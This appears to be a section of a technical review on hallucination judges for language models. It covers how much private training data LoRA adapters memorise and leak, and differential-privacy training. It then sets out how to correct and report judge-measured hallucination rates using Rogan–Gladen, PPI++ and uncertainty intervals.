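In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) first measured how much information an adapter can hold. They trained adapters on sequences of random tokens, which a model cannot predict from its knowledge of language, so any improvement in its predictions must come from memory. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information.

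The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with about 4 for full fine-tuning. A rank-16 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could store 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. That is enough for a great many names and account numbers, but it is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters.

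Tan and colleagues then planted made-up secrets in an ordinary training task. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit number that appeared once in the training set, but 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reported a more reassuring result. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each model generate 1,000 texts, and checked those texts for copied or paraphrased passages. LoRA models produced almost none, even when every training example appeared 20 times. With full fine-tuning and the same repetition, the rate of paraphrased copying exceeded 50%.

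The two findings are compatible because an adapter can store a secret without ever producing it unprompted. Tan and colleagues measured what an adapter stored when they already knew the secret and the question that went with it, while Wang and Li looked for copying in freely generated text. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that LoRA models still memorised a substantial amount after 20 passes through the data, but that joining short examples into longer sequences greatly reduced memorisation.

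A person's presence in a training set can be sensitive even if the model reveals nothing else, for example when the set consists of complaints or the records of one clinic. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tested whether someone with the fine-tuned weights could tell training records from similar ones. The best result was an AUROC of 0.775, well above chance but too weak to be sure about any one record. Comparing the adapted model with its public base model made the inference easier, and anyone who downloads an adapter normally knows which base model it needs. Dropout, which randomly switches off some values during training, and leaving some layers out of fine-tuning both reduced the risk without making the model much less useful.

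A judge that returns only a label probably memorises less private text than these experiments suggest. Tan and colleagues trained the model to output the secrets, whereas a judge receives private text as input and learns to output one of two labels. Wang and Li cite earlier research in which models memorised less from classification than from summarisation or dialogue.

A judge that also writes explanations poses a greater privacy risk, because its training responses may repeat names and figures from the source text. For FaithLens, most of this risk would come from the supervised stage. In Tan and colleagues' test, a model trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO memorized none of the planted secrets, because it rarely or never produced them and so had little chance to be rewarded for them.

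Until someone tests directly whether hallucination judges leak their training data, an organisation should protect an adapter as carefully as the records used to train it. Deleting a record from the training set does not remove it from an existing adapter, so the organisation would also have to retrain. Removing names and duplicate records, and avoiding unnecessary training passes, should reduce how much the adapter can leak.

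### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. A training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε (epsilon) gives strong protection. At ε = 0.1, including a record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000.

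The usual training method has three steps:

1. For each example, calculate the gradient, the change to the weights that would reduce the model's error on it.
2. Shrink any gradient that exceeds a fixed size, so that no example can have an unusually large effect.
3. Add random noise before updating the weights.

With LoRA, the noise affects only the adapter.

Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, applied this to small encoders (11 to 42 million parameters) that label radiology reports with findings such as pneumonia or a fracture. The table shows the best weighted F1 scores on chest X-ray reports. Weighted F1 averages the scores for each label and gives common labels more influence.

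| Training method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| LoRA with differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.89 |
| LoRA without differential privacy | 0.90 |
| Full fine-tuning without differential privacy | 0.96 |

Adding privacy protection lowered the score by only one point here, while using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning lowered it by about six. Without privacy protection, LoRA scored 18 points below full fine-tuning on a second set of reports, from CT scans (0.79 against 0.97). LoRA has come much closer to full fine-tuning in other studies with well-chosen learning rates, so better tuning might recover some of this loss.

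The one-point loss is less impressive given that ε = 10 is a weak privacy guarantee. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their methods section. Accuracy fell as they strengthened the guarantee. It is also unclear whether their models met the stated guarantee, because their formula for the amount of noise, σ = 1.25/ε, leaves out δ and the number of training steps, both of which the usual calculation needs.

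Differential privacy reduced one sign of memorisation. As ε fell, the models' completions of partial reports became less similar to the originals. Without differential privacy, a fine-tuned GPT-2 model had reproduced the exact measurements in one patient's report (24 × 17 mm) and sometimes continued with the next patient's record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues left for future work whether outsiders could infer that a record was in the training data. Ran and colleagues tested this on larger models and found that differential privacy did not both reduce the risk and keep the models useful.

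The radiology models are the closest available comparison for a hallucination judge, since they also read private text and return labels. Their task is easier in one respect, because a report usually names the finding, while a judge has to compare a claim with a source text. A judge may therefore lose more accuracy from the same amount of noise. A low-rank adapter should help, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that higher ranks needed more noise for the same privacy guarantee and lowered the F1 score.

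An organisation also has to decide what counts as one record. Bhattacharjee and colleagues merged each patient's X-ray reports into one record, so their privacy guarantee covers all of a patient's reports together. If a company treats each support chat as a record, a guarantee of ε = 1 weakens to ε = 10 for a customer with ten chats in the training set.

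## How should a hallucination rate measured by a judge be reported?

The share of outputs that a judge flags differs from the hallucination rate because the judge misses some hallucinations and wrongly flags some sound outputs, and the two errors rarely cancel. A developer who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct for both, but the correction needs many human labels and can make comparisons between systems worse.

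### From flagged share to hallucination rate

Let r be the true rate, meaning the share of outputs that human raters would label as hallucinated (their own mistakes carry over into every figure below). The judge flags a share Se of those outputs, where Se is its sensitivity. It also flags a share 1 − Sp of the sound ones, where Sp is its specificity. The total share flagged, f, is therefore

f = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r)

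Collecting the terms in r gives f = (1 − Sp) + r × (Se + Sp − 1), so

r = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

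Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can give very different hallucination rates. Liu, Xue and colleagues compared the Decider and gpt-6-sol on faithfulness, and both had a balanced accuracy of 82.65%. The Decider had a sensitivity of 68.5% and a specificity of 96.8%, while gpt-6-sol had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 71.2%. The table shows the hallucination rate that would be measured with each judge at three true rates.

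| True rate | Decider flags | Decider's precision | gpt-6-sol flags | gpt-6-sol's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 18% | 29.5% | 3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 70% | 35.3% | 27% |
| 30% | 22.8% | 90% | 48.4% | 58% |

At a true rate of 10%, one judge suggests that about one output in ten is hallucinated and the other more than one in three. The correction brings them back together:

- **Decider:** (0.0973 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.685 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.0653 / 0.653 = 10%
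- **gpt-6-sol:** (0.3533 + 0.712 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.712 − 1) = 0.0653 / 0.653 = 10%

The Decider's raw figure of 9.7% is nearly right only by luck, because its misses and false alarms cancel out at a true rate of about 9%. It overestimates lower rates and underestimates higher ones. For gpt-6-sol, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 83%.

Raw figures also understate improvement. With either judge, the flagged share changes by only 0.653 points for each one-point change in the true rate. If a company halved its true hallucination rate from 10% to 5%, gpt-6-sol's flagged share would fall only from 35.3% to 32.1%.

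Readers can quickly check any published rate, because the share of answers the judge flags divided by the true rate equals the judge's sensitivity divided by its precision. In Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), *The Illusion of Progress*, GPT-4o-mini caught 95.7% of the wrong answers in a sample of 200, with a precision of 73.6%. It therefore flagged about 1.3 times as many answers as the human raters did. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the judge disagreed with a word-overlap score, so the ratio on ordinary answers could differ.

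### Biased rankings

If a judge made errors at the same rates on every system, it would shrink the differences between systems but keep them in the right order. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on 11 human-labelled datasets and found that judges' error rates often differ between systems.

GPT-4-turbo and a small MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy on one set of dialogue summaries, but GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 points, while the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2. When Godbole and Jia counted whole summaries instead of claims, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points, because a summary counts as unsupported if any one of its claims is.

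The error also varied with the system being tested. On recent news articles, GPT-4-turbo as a judge overestimated the hallucination rate of small models by 7.3 points and that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by 0.8. A leaderboard based on its judgments would exaggerate the larger models' lead by more than six points. Writing style is one likely cause. All five judges tended to reject supported claims that heavily paraphrased the source and to accept unsupported claims that copied most of its wording, so a system that paraphrases heavily can appear to hallucinate more than it does.

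Godbole and Jia then checked pairs of systems. GPT-4-turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs on average, and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck was wrong about 20%. A judge was wrong if it reported a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none, or missed one that they did show. No judge reversed a significant difference. So these judges were fairly reliable at identifying the better of two clearly different systems, but poor at telling whether two similar systems differed at all.

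### When error rates differ between systems

The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot fix a ranking if the developer measures the judge's error rates on one system and applies them to another. Suppose that two systems both hallucinate 10% of the time, and that the Decider catches 68.5% of the older system's hallucinations but only 35% of the newer system's, which are subtler. Its specificity is 96.8% on both. The Decider flags 6.4% of the newer system's outputs, and the correction based on the older system turns this into 4.9%, so the newer system appears to hallucinate half as much as the older one. This scenario is realistic, since the Decider did far worse on responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than on those from Llama-2 models.

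Godbole and Jia tested this kind of reuse on RAGTruth. They measured MiniCheck's error rates on one of six systems, used them to correct its estimates for the other five, and repeated this for each system. They also tested adjusting MiniCheck's threshold until the share it flagged matched the human-labelled rate on the first system. The table gives the average error in the estimated hallucination rate, in percentage points.

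| Material | No correction | Rogan–Gladen | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Overviews of structured records | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four kinds of material. It did the most harm when the judge's error rates were measured on output from GPT-3.5-turbo, the system with the fewest hallucinations, because that output gave few examples for measuring how well the judge caught them. In that case, the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries reached 65.6 points. Godbole and Jia advise against using the best system to measure the judge's error rates.

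Adjusting the threshold worked better every time, but it needs a judge that returns a score. The adjusted threshold balances misses against false alarms at one true hallucination rate, so the balance shifts for a system with a very different rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can reverse a comparison. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from an exam benchmark, which tested correctness rather than faithfulness. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows the estimated difference when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers favour Gemma.

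| Method | Estimated difference in points |
|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

The shared correction more than doubled the error in an already wrong answer, and its interval would have convinced most readers. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed this false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference, described below, got the direction right but overestimated the size.

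Fiedler's main diagnostic is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction. The correction divides any mismatch in error rates between systems by J, so a low J magnifies the mismatch. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, compared with 0.65 for both judges in the earlier example. A gap that large is a clear warning, but finding no gap is less reassuring. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, Fiedler found no significant difference in J, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead.

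### Too few labels and rare hallucinations

Estimates of a judge's sensitivity and specificity come from a sample, and a small sample can produce an impossible corrected rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to recommendation systems that suggest titles missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate came from three labelled titles, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

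The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, because with f = 0 the formula gives zero or less whatever the judge's error rates are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that flagged nothing in a batch in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula also can't be used for a judge that does no better than guessing, since J is then zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes it a condition of the method that the judge flag real failures at a higher rate than sound outputs.

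When hallucinations are rare, specificity must be estimated precisely. At a true rate of 1%, the Decider flags 3.9% of outputs, and more than four in five of those flags are false alarms. If the developer's estimate of its specificity is off by one percentage point, the corrected rate is −0.5% when the estimate is too low and 2.5% when it is too high. Estimating specificity to within one point takes about 1,200 labelled outputs without hallucinations, and even then the corrected rate could plausibly be anywhere between those two figures.

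### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, an American company that makes AI tools for schools, encountered the same arithmetic in its daily use of judges. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 prompted judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure in its products. Most look for problems unrelated to hallucination, such as excessive praise or truncated answers, but two check for false or ungrounded claims. Staff review the flags to decide what to change in a product.

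The company ran all 21 judges on 2,482 synthetic test cases. They raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. The team then made three changes:

- **Panels:** most judges now run several times on the same case, up to five, and flag it only if every run does. The first pass ends the process, which keeps the cost down.
- **Models:** the team chose the underlying model separately for each judge.
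- **Rubrics:** the written criteria now reserve a fail for clear failures, and in some cases for failures that dominate the whole response.

On the same cases, the revised judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, raising precision to 48.9%. They also caught all 570 deliberately severe failures, though several of them had previously missed some.

The outputs were identical in both runs, yet the number of flags fell by 98%. A dashboard of raw flag rates would have shown an enormous improvement in the products. When failures are rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can make many of the flags wrong. The 21 judges gave about 52,000 verdicts in each run, so their false-alarm rate fell from roughly 7.6% to 0.09%, but half of the remaining flags were still wrong.

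Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge limits in their evidence. They checked the original flags with both fixed rules and people but the later ones only with people, so the two precision figures are not strictly comparable. They tuned the judges on the same cases they report, which probably makes the results look better. They also did not measure how many moderate failures the new judges miss. A panel that must be unanimous should miss more than a single judge. If each of three runs caught 80% of failures and their mistakes were independent, the panel would catch only 51%. Repeated runs of one model share most of their mistakes, so the real loss is likely to be smaller, and so is the reduction in false alarms. Rohlfs and colleagues accept more missed failures in exchange for fewer false alarms because staff time is scarce and separate safeguards operate in real time.

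### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the flagged share without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's flagged share is from the human rate on a random sample, then shifts the overall figure by that amount:

estimated rate = share flagged overall + (human rate in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

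Suppose a judge flags 973 of 10,000 outputs, or 9.7%. People label a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 and mark 22 as hallucinated (11%). The judge flagged 18 of the same 200 (9%), so its rate on the sample was two percentage points too low. Adding those two points to 9.7% gives an estimated rate of 11.7%.

A refinement called PPI++ decides how much to trust the judge:

estimated rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample)

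Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how closely the verdicts track the human labels. If the judge's 18 flags include 14 of the 22 real hallucinations, the best λ is about 0.72 and the estimate is 11.5%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, the basic method gives a narrower interval than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. It also proves that no standard method does better than well-tuned PPI++ when the verdicts are yes or no. Its formulas give the following 95% margins of error for the two judges from the earlier example, with a true rate of 10%, 10,000 judged outputs and 200 random labels.

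| Method | Decider | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±4.8 points | ±9.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 points | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.1 points | ±3.8 points |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, both judges give a worse estimate than the 200 labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be better than one from human labels alone.

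The table also separates two judges that balanced accuracy rates as equal. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, measures a judge's usefulness by ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels. The effective sample size is

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

where n is the number of human labels and N the total number of outputs. In the example, ρ² is 0.44 for the Decider, so its verdicts make 200 labels worth about 350. At the rate of four minutes a label used earlier, that saves about $250. For gpt-6-sol, ρ² is 0.17 and the 200 labels are worth about 239. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. False alarms hurt gpt-6-sol here because sound outputs are so common. At a higher true rate, it would do better.

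In Chen and colleagues' own test of weak judges on Chatbot Arena, PPI++ with about 45 human labels gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. Using 45 labels without a judge would give a narrower interval, of about 25 points.

### Which correction to use

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled set to be a random sample of the outputs being measured. Developers often include extra hallucinations in that set to learn more about the judge's misses, which makes the estimate wrong. If half of the labelled outputs were hallucinated, the Decider would flag 35.9% of the set, 14.1 points too few. Adding 14.1 points to the 9.7% it flags among ordinary outputs gives 23.9%, when the true rate is 10%. Rogan–Gladen would still give the right answer, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on how common hallucinations are. Lee and colleagues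 prefer it for this reason.

PPI++ is the better method when the labels are a fresh random sample from each system. If the labels are older or deliberately enriched, Rogan–Gladen is the only one of the two that can work, provided that the judge's error rates have not changed. A fresh random sample is safer, since results from Godbole and Jia and from Fiedler suggest that these rates often change.

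The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with human raters. In Arawjo's simulations, using a biased judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 produced false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, rather than the 5% the statistical test should have allowed. For judges that give scores on a scale, the risk was highest when agreement was almost perfect. A plausible explanation is that such a judge has little random error to hide its bias, so the bias looks like a real effect.

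A constructed example in the same paper compares two styles of feedback, scored out of 25. The judge is biased towards long texts, which almost exactly cancels the real advantage of the plainer, shorter style. The raw scores differ by −0.08 points. Correcting them with 15 human labels per style gives a difference of 1.43 points in favour of the plain style, close to the true value of 1.5. The judge's agreement with the human scores was 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

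Arawjo asks for at least 30 human labels per system and sets an absolute minimum of 15. Both are too low for hallucination rates. At a true rate of 10%, a random sample of 30 contains three hallucinations on average and none about 4% of the time. If the sample contains none and the judge flags none, the method treats the judge as perfect.

### Stating the uncertainty

The most common interval for a judged rate counts only the number of outputs judged. For gpt-6-sol in the example, it would be 35.3% ± 0.9 points, which looks precise and is 25 points from the truth. A proper interval also includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. For Rogan–Gladen, the standard error is approximately

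√[ f(1 − f)/N + r² × Se(1 − Se)/n_h + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n_s ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where n_h and n_s are the numbers of hallucinated and sound outputs with human labels. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. With gpt-6-sol, about 95% of the variance comes from the third term, the uncertainty in specificity, so extra labels on sound outputs would help far more than extra labels on hallucinated ones. Lee and colleagues give a procedure that uses a small pilot sample to decide how many of each to collect.

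Simulation can replace the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier that had caught 61 of 70 positive cases and passed 91 of 94 negative ones. The researchers redrew the main sample and both error rates 10,000 times, applied the correction each time, and took the middle 95% of the results. They also set any negative estimate to zero, which is reasonable if reported.

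Fiedler and Arawjo both offer reporting checklists. Adapted to hallucination, a report should give:

- the raw flagged share, the corrected rate and the method of correction
- a 95% interval that includes the uncertainty from the human labels
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with the counts behind them
- how the developer chose the outputs for labelling, who labelled them, and how well the raters agreed
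- the unit judged (a claim, a sentence or a whole answer) and the definition of hallucination
- the judge's exact version, prompt and threshold
- for a comparison, separate error rates for each system

The report should name the version of the model used as the judge, because a new version can change the measured rate. When a supplier upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, with no real change in the products.

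Developers without human labels can still publish the flagged share, as long as they call it that. With the 200 labels from the example above, a full statement could read: "The judge flagged 9.7% of 10,000 answers. Human raters labelled a random 200 of these answers and found 22 hallucinated. The judge had flagged 14 of those 22 and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 178. The estimated hallucination rate, using PPI++, is 11.5% (95% interval 8.3–14.8%)."
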